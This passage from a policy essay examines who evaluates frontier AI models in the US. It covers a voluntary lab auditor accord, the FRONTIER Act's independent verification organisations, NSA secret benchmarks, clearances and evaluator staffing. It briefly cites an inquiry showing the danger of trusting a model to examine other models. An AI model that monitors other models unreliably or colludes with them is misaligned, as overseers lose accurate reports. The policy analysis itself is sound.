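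The September accord offers weaker protection than the bill. The six companies that signed it promised to hire external auditors, and in early December they agreed to do so by 31 December. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the accord does leave her question open.

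### Secrets and staff

If outside evaluators are better at testing, that answers only part of the intelligence agencies' case. Leicht expects the agencies to claim better information and better security as well as more capacity. An evaluator may design excellent hacking tests without knowing which weaknesses foreign spies are trying to exploit. The NSA can always say that its secret benchmark found something the public tests missed, and an evaluator without a security clearance can't check that claim.

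The government could give evaluators clearances, as it does for many contractors. They could then run the benchmark, but they could not publish what they learned, and officials could end their work by withdrawing their clearances, a decision courts rarely overturn. It might work better if a few cleared staff checked the NSA's methods while their colleagues continued to publish unclassified tests. The FRONTIER Act makes the public testing possible, because IVOs would use their own methods and not need the NSA's benchmark.

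The shortage of people may be harder to fix. If all six companies that signed the accord met the bill's thresholds, IVOs would have to write at least 12 full reports a year, plus a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer held. Most people with the right experience work for the developers, which can pay them more. The bill also requires IVOs to be independent of the developers, but a strict rule against hiring former employees would leave few candidates, and a loose one would let people assess their friends' work.

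Outside evaluators already have some capacity. Gadinis says that METR spent a month this spring with unreleased models at four companies at once. AI can also do more of the routine testing, although the OpenAI inquiry shows the danger of trusting a model to examine other models. Leicht is right that evaluators are the largest pool of expertise outside the developers, but the pool is still small, and officials could hire from it too.

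### Restraining the agencies or supplying them

An evaluator can limit officials if other people can read its findings. The Commerce Department and Anthropic gave conflicting impressions of what CAISI had found about Fable 5. Congress could have checked both accounts if an outside evaluator had published its own assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could present a favourable IVO report at its hearing on an emergency order, and the commerce secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the restriction.

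Private evaluators are also harder for a president to redirect than civil servants. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House could not directly reassign METR's staff, though under the bill a political appointee could revoke an IVO's licence.

As drafted, however, the verification scheme would probably do more to inform the government than to restrain it. The Commerce Department would get regular, unredacted access to assessments of each company's most sensitive work, including models nobody outside the company has used. The assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the bill does not appear to stop the department from sharing them with the NSA. An IVO's warning could prompt an emergency order, but the secretary could also issue one despite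 an IVO's reassurance. The secretary must consult the under secretary first, but need not respond to the IVO's latest report.

Congress could correct much of that imbalance by requiring the secretary to respond in writing to the latest report and explain any disagreement. Officials could still act on secret intelligence, but they would find it harder to ignore an inconvenient public finding.

The White House has so far accepted outside auditors while keeping security officials involved. The companies agreed on their December deadline with a government task force on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of his deputies is Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic.
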